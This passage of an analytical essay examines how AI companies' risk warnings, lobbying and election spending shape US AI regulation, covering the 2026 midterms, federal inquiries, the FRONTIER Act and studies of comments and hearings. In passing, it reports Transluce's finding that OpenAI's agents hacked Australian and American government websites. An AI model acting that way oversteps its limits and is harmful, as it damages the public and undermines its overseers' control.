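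Amodei gave a fuller answer on 30 November, when he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Testing by government agencies or licensed evaluators would meet part of Stosz's objection, but only once Congress passed such a law. Anthropic had meanwhile begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi calls even the standards Anthropic holds itself to "woefully inadequate", but notes that Amodei offers his principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws.

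### Inquiries that didn't wait for the president

Some officials started investigations while Trump was dismissing the risk. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. If so, neither that disclosure nor the September warnings can have prompted it, but an earlier warning, such as Anthropic's about Mythos in April, could have.

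The FTC can also act against companies that deceive their customers, so it may be able to enforce a public promise about safety. In November, the law firm WilmerHale told clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments matched what they were telling Congress and regulators (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A company that breaks the Accord might therefore face legal trouble even though the Accord itself is not legally binding.

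In the Senate, Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September. He belongs to Trump's party, but he had proposed licensing for advanced AI with Richard Blumenthal three years earlier, so his interest predated the new warnings. He was also investigating one of the companies that had issued them, and companies that ask for oversight rarely want that kind.

Australia's parliament also held a hearing. Australian politicians had their own reason to pay attention, because Transluce revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked Australian and American government websites. Transluce is an outside evaluator, so in this case governments weren't relying only on what a developer chose to disclose.

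In all three, officials are trying to find things out for themselves. None has produced a rule yet, and their evidence will come largely from the companies' own records. But an investigator who can demand documents, as the FTC can, is in a stronger position than an official who has been briefed.

### Voters and the new Congress

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Pressure from voters is thus a third possible source of regulation, alongside developers' warnings and officials' own assessments.

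The poll doesn't show what voters wanted, however, because its question combined AI and data centres, and someone angry about an electricity bill may have little in common with someone who fears extinction. WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, on utility bills that people blame on data centres, and on the time children spend with chatbots. Amodei had also warned about economic disruption, but the developers said little about utility bills or children's chatbot use in their September appeals. Voters seem to have developed most of these concerns from their own lives or the news.

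Developers may still have contributed to the general unease. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", had spread widely online in September. He was warning against his own employer, so his post is hard to count as part of a corporate campaign. However, the Associated Press reported that the companies treated it as a chance to draw attention to their safety work.

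House members of both parties responded by forming an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Its three chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The members plan to help write bills. They also want to assess the causes quickly and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. They would rely on their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, so part of their information would again come from the companies whose systems had failed.

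Democrats elsewhere in Congress were preparing to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, had declined to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to keep the subject for themselves. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to block the release of catastrophically dangerous models. These requests overlap with what OpenAI and Amodei wanted, though neither company's September proposals included liability rules.

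The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed sign of what Congress might do. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also worked with her on the draft Great American AI Act. In November Politico reported that she was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override state AI laws only where they were weaker than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

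These changes probably have different causes. Much of the industry had long asked for broad preemption, and Trahan dropped it just after her party won Congress and six more governorships, so she needed Republican votes less and had more reason to protect state laws. The July incidents are enough to explain the expanded reporting, although OpenAI had also asked for mandatory reports.

The requirements on self-improvement are harder to explain without the developers' influence. No publicly known accident had involved self-improvement, and it isn't among the campaign issues that WilmerHale lists. Most of what outsiders know about AI systems helping to build their successors comes from the companies doing it, and in September both OpenAI and Amodei had given it as a main reason for regulation. Coxon had also raised the subject, and researchers discussed it long before these companies existed.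 If Trahan's earlier draft lacked the requirement because nobody had yet pressed her for it, her office's correspondence between September and November would show who later did.

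## Studies of hearings, comments, interviews and news coverage

Trahan's correspondence would explain only one bill. To learn how AI companies influence policy more generally, researchers have collected thousands of public comments, fifteen hours of Senate testimony and a hundred news stories. Most of these studies cover only one step between a warning and a rule, usually what companies tell governments, because much of that is public.

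### What companies write to the government

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. It released the replies in April, and The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) presented their number as a sign of Americans' interest in AI. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed all 10,068 replies. They read 45 closely, mostly from companies and trade groups, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to sort the full set by worldview, with labels such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate". In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo chose the same worldview about 85 per cent of the time, so roughly one label in seven may depend on the choice of model.

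Technology companies mostly wanted American leadership and light regulation. Few argued for protection against catastrophic risks, and Anthropic was the notable exception. The paper describes traditional business suppliers as more attentive to responsible AI than frontier developers and internet platforms, though readers may want to bear in mind that Carvão is a former IBM executive.

If warnings of catastrophe were the industry's main way of influencing policy, these replies should contain more of them. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier. But the request carried out an order by President Trump on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so companies that wanted to be heard had good reason to write about leadership. Officials' known opinions affect what companies tell them, so a study of comments will reflect some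 of the government's preferences along with the industry's.

Carvão and colleagues published their paper in June, a month before the plan came out, so they couldn't check which comments the White House had used. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, later compared the comments with the White House's priorities. It noted that the plan doesn't bind federal agencies, unlike the three executive orders that came with it. So even a close match between a company's comment and the plan would be evidence of influence on the administration's intentions, not on a rule.

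Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in comments to ten federal agencies. They began with 13,698 comments on 40 dockets, the public files in which an agency collects responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. They included only dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They then removed comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and some others, which left 2,664. They used a language model to find every source these comments cited. On a test set they had marked by hand, the model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the type.

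A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. A university comment of the same length cited nearly ten.

| Commenter | All citations, compared with a business comment of equal length | Research articles, compared in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | no clear difference |
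| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. That seems right within the limits of their comparison, but it holds length equal and so leaves out sheer volume, which was part of Wendy Wagner's concern. In their model, a comment twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company can match a university's citations by writing twice as much. Businesses also submitted more comments than any other group, 709.

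Counting citations also misses unpublished evidence. A professor who cites thirty articles refers officials to published work. A developer that describes its own unpublished safety tests may cite nothing, yet it gives officials information they can't get from anyone else. If officials depend on developers, they probably depend on them for this kind of information.

Over half of 779 commenters cited work by their own organisation at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, and thirteen were civil society groups. Preprints, which haven't yet been peer reviewed, made up 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further research.

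### What agencies do with the comments

Tran and colleagues couldn't measure how often officials read a well-sourced comment and ignore it, partly because many of their 40 dockets haven't produced a rule. They summarise a study by Alexander Love, *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), that covers 854 federal rules on all subjects from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited public comments in explaining a rule, about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

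A government document that cites OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The remaining third of citations doesn't establish influence either, because an agency may change its text for reasons its own staff had already given and then credit a commenter. Love's result is still consistent with businesses having a disproportionate influence on final rules, which Susan Webb Yackee and others found in earlier research that Tran and colleagues also describe. An agency could reject most of what businesses ask for and still accept more from them than from anyone else.

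In a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Officials who regulate AI may be different, because many have fewer specialists to interpret the data. But if they have similar preferences, a developer's test results should influence them more than its chief executive's speeches. The Trump administration's responses to Anthropic are consistent with this, since it attacked the company's general warnings but took the Mythos findings seriously.

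Some governments make it easier than others for outsiders to trace a comment's effect. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia reported on the comments they had requested. In its report on the risks of openly released models, the American government said it had sought comments but didn't show how they had affected the report. Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after the consultation closed. It said citizens' suggestions had improved the document, but it kept the draft's structure and content. Australia linked specific concerns to specific measures, such as a temporary expert group to design safeguards.

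The Colombian consultation probably changed little, because six days is very little time to read comments and rewrite a national plan. The Australian case is harder to judge, because officials who link a measure to public comments may be describing what persuaded them or citing public support for something they already planned. Someone with access to the earlier drafts could check their claim.

### What senators and state committees said

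Researchers can observe companies and officials together at hearings. Leach studied the transcripts of six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, the series that began with Altman's testimony. She coded passages of about three lines and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are defending American values by building it.

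Her best example is about AI's benefits. In May 2023 Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't. Two months later, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. He may have taken these examples from Altman, though people had been saying similar things about AI for years.

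The order of events supports her argument on inevitability less well. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia, who said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May, and Dally at the third, in September, so Booker can't have borrowed the phrase from Dally's testimony. The phrase is also a cliché, so the fact that both men used it is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

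Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but this depends partly on how she classifies them. For the first five hearings, she lists eight witnesses only as members of the industry. She lists two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as both academics and members of the industry, although senators heard them mainly as critics or independent scientists. The sixth hearing was for insiders and included people who had left the companies, such as the researcher Margaret Mitchell. The industry was still the largest group, but the senators heard many people who had no reason to repeat its arguments.

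None of the three beliefs is a warning. Leach thinks the hearings neglected present harms, but she blames the promise of future benefits rather than talk of extinction. She also connects the belief in inevitability to Blumenthal's dismissal of a pause in AI development, of which he said, "I don't think it's going to happen". The frontier developers hadn't asked for a pause either. If their testimony narrowed the policies he would consider, their confidence that AI was coming may have mattered more than their fears about it.

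State governments have also written their own assessments. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues found in *Regulating AI* (2026) that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published at least one report. The researchers scored how deeply each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in each part of the economy, and compared the risks with a catalogue drawn from academic research. The states gave more attention to the benefits than to the risks. Their discussions of risk were often brief and vague, and only partly matched the academic literature.

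Committees influenced by the developers' warnings would presumably have written more about risk. The reports' optimism could have come from developers, who also promise benefits, or from state politicians, who want the jobs and investment. The reports give the conclusions of an official assessment but don't identify the briefings or documents that led to it. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a separate finding that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have encouraged those laws, or legislators who already wanted them may have set up committees first.

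### What experts and journalists report

Interviews can reveal parts of the process that public documents don't. Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy how the industry influences that policy. The experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, management of information in 9, and the industry's social standing and the media in 7 each.

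Warnings seem best suited to agenda-setting, so the first figure gives some support to people who think the warnings matter. But a company can also set the agenda by talking about China or economic growth. The experts' main fears were that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. The first two are what one would expect from ordinary lobbying against rules. The last is close to Kayser-Bril's complaint that concern about extinction crowds out concern about discrimination. Regulation so strict that it keeps out competitors, which David Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting, wasn't among the experts' main fears.

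A count of this kind shows how many interviewees thought of a channel of influence, but it is weak evidence of how much influence companies have through it. It gives an expert who saw a company change an official's mind the same weight as one who only read about the meeting in Politico and could add nothing to the article. People who work on AI policy in Washington read the same reports and talk to one another, so 15 similar answers are weaker evidence than 15 independent observations. The interviews took place by October 2024, before SB 53, the Mythos announcement and the White House Accord.

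Birhane and colleagues used news stories instead. They listed 27 mechanisms by which companies might capture regulation, drawing on earlier research and journalism. They tested the list on 25 articles, then applied it to 75 more from Reuters. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the stories appeared around four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, or about two and a half per story.

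The most common capture mechanisms involved shaping how people talk and think about AI, or breaking laws such as copyright and privacy law and interpreting them in contentious ways. The three most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires companies to be free of it. Warnings of catastrophe aren't among them. However, the researchers were looking for arguments that excuse capture, so their categories may not fit a company that uses a warning to ask for stricter rules well.

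News coverage can show that a company made an argument on a certain date. A good reporter can find much more, as Perrigo did when he obtained OpenAI's private paper to the European Commission. But most stories about a summit report what people said there, so the argument that "regulation stifles innovation" would appear in them whether or not it persuaded any official.

Some of the industry's dominance in a sample of news stories will also reflect whom reporters choose to contact. Birhane and colleagues cite research in which 67 per cent of the people quoted in New York Times coverage of AI represented technology companies and 6 per cent represented civil society. Those quotes may influence officials who read the stories, but this is different from persuading a minister directly.

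At all four events, governments and companies were negotiating or meeting in public, so one would expect company arguments there. The sample can't show how often such arguments work. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and say that it doesn't measure the extent of capture. One of the researchers told the university that they couldn't draw a causal link between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, but thought that the first "seems to hint at" the second.

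### Experiments on the public and on legislators

An experiment avoids some of these problems, because the researcher decides who gets the warning. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how worried the participants were about different risks.

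People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which participants cared much more about to begin with. This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other risks. It is also some evidence for agenda-setting, since a few headlines raised concern about the risk they described.

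The study doesn't settle what happens in a legislature, where time is scarce. A senator can be equally worried about biased hiring software and engineered pandemics and still have time for only one hearing before the summer. The drafters of the EU's code of practice could have made discrimination an optional risk without caring less about it. The participants also read headlines only once, whereas officials in Washington have heard the same warnings for years from people they know.

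In an experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. They recorded whether the legislators engaged with the material offered. Some emails told a story about AI and others provided expert information. The stories got about as much engagement as the expert information, and both got more than a plain message.

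A vivid warning could therefore get a legislator's attention even if it contained little technical evidence. But following a link in an email takes a few seconds and doesn't commit a legislator to a vote. The emails also came from a think tank. Legislators might discount the same story from a company with a product to sell, or take it more seriously because the company was speaking about its own product. Repeating the experiment with different senders would help show whether legislators give developers' warnings any special weight.

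Surveys can show whether officials' opinions changed, but less easily why. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Democrats favoured regulation more consistently in both years, but support among Republicans grew to a majority by 2023. The release of ChatGPT, the pause letter, the extinction statement and many news stories about people using AI to cheat on homework all came between the two surveys, and any of them might have made officials more favourable to regulation.

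### Lobbying totals

Companies' lobbying spending is much easier to measure than officials' thinking, because American law requires lobbyists to report it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the watchdog group that criticised the congressional fellowships in 2023. The three companies' spending that quarter was 61 per cent higher than in the same quarter of 2025. They had spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

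Even this figure is less exact than it seems. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the companies' filings for the quarter and gets only $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. It attributes the difference to accounting. Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two used the lobbying law's, so their totals aren't strictly comparable.

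Anthropic and OpenAI still spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times. Lobbyists earned almost $130 million in 2025 for work that involved AI, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). If influence depended only on spending, the companies best known for warning about AI risks would have less of it than several companies that rarely give such warnings.

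The filings list subjects but usually don't give the company's position. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety and copyright. OpenAI might have asked for stricter assessments or weaker ones. It also lobbied for antitrust protection for companies that share information. This fits Amodei's complaint that competition law makes it hard for developers to coordinate a slowdown, but the protection would also help companies that wanted to coordinate for worse reasons.

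Spending also rises when companies feel threatened. POGO connects the record quarter to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of greater regulation, citing the American Action Forum's count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. A company may hire ten lobbyists to fight a strict bill and still fail to stop it, while a company facing no bill hires none. Lobbying would then be correlated with stricter regulation, even if every lobbyist had weakened the bill somewhat. If Hall and Deardorff are right, heavy lobbying spending may also have paid for research and drafting for sympathetic legislators without changing anyone's opinion.

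Warnings cost almost nothing. Amodei's September essay and the dinner conversation that reportedly led to the White House Accord would add little to a company's quarterly spending.

### Election spending

AI companies and their backers spent far more on the November 2026 elections than on lobbying. Two networks of political committees did most of the election spending. One, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. It received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The other, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its main organisation, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That $40 million is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying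 in the first nine months of the year.

The election figures show that not all of the money opposes regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
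| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future won 41 of its 48 races (85 per cent), while Public First won 59 per cent. Leading the Future's higher rate may not reflect the effect of its spending, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. For example, a hypothetical group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 per cent chance can expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect.

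Competitive races give a better idea of what money can do. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures combine the two industries' spending. They also don't prove the money was useless, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere that night and the spending may have narrowed some losses.

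Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. It spent $27.38 million on them, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June and blamed AI "oligarchs", but the side that spent less had won, which makes it harder to argue that AI money decided the race.

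The defeat may still have influenced other politicians. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of advertising against her, and she may drop the bill before anyone spends money. Carpenter and Moss similarly describe regulators who hold back for fear of retaliation. The legislator may also have noticed that Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. Counting wins and losses would not capture either effect.

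Public First also gives Anthropic a way to influence regulation without persuading officials, because election money can help elect candidates who already accept its warnings. OpenAI's position is more confusing. On 9 September it sent Congress a letter asking for mandatory safety rules, while its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict ones. About three weeks later, Brockman told staff that the group had become a distraction and that he had no plans to give it more money, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. He and his wife had by then given it $25 million. A legislator trying to work out what OpenAI wanted could reasonably have paid more attention to the donations than to the letter.

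The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that such spending often shapes what successful candidates do in office. The group campaigns for tighter limits on money in politics, and it relies largely on the history of other industries, such as oil, drugs and cryptocurrency. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide a more direct test when it votes on whether federal law should override state AI laws, which the two networks disagree about. But both networks chose candidates who seemed to share their views, so if members backed by Leading the Future vote for broad preemption, researchers will have to find out whether those members already supported it before the spending began.
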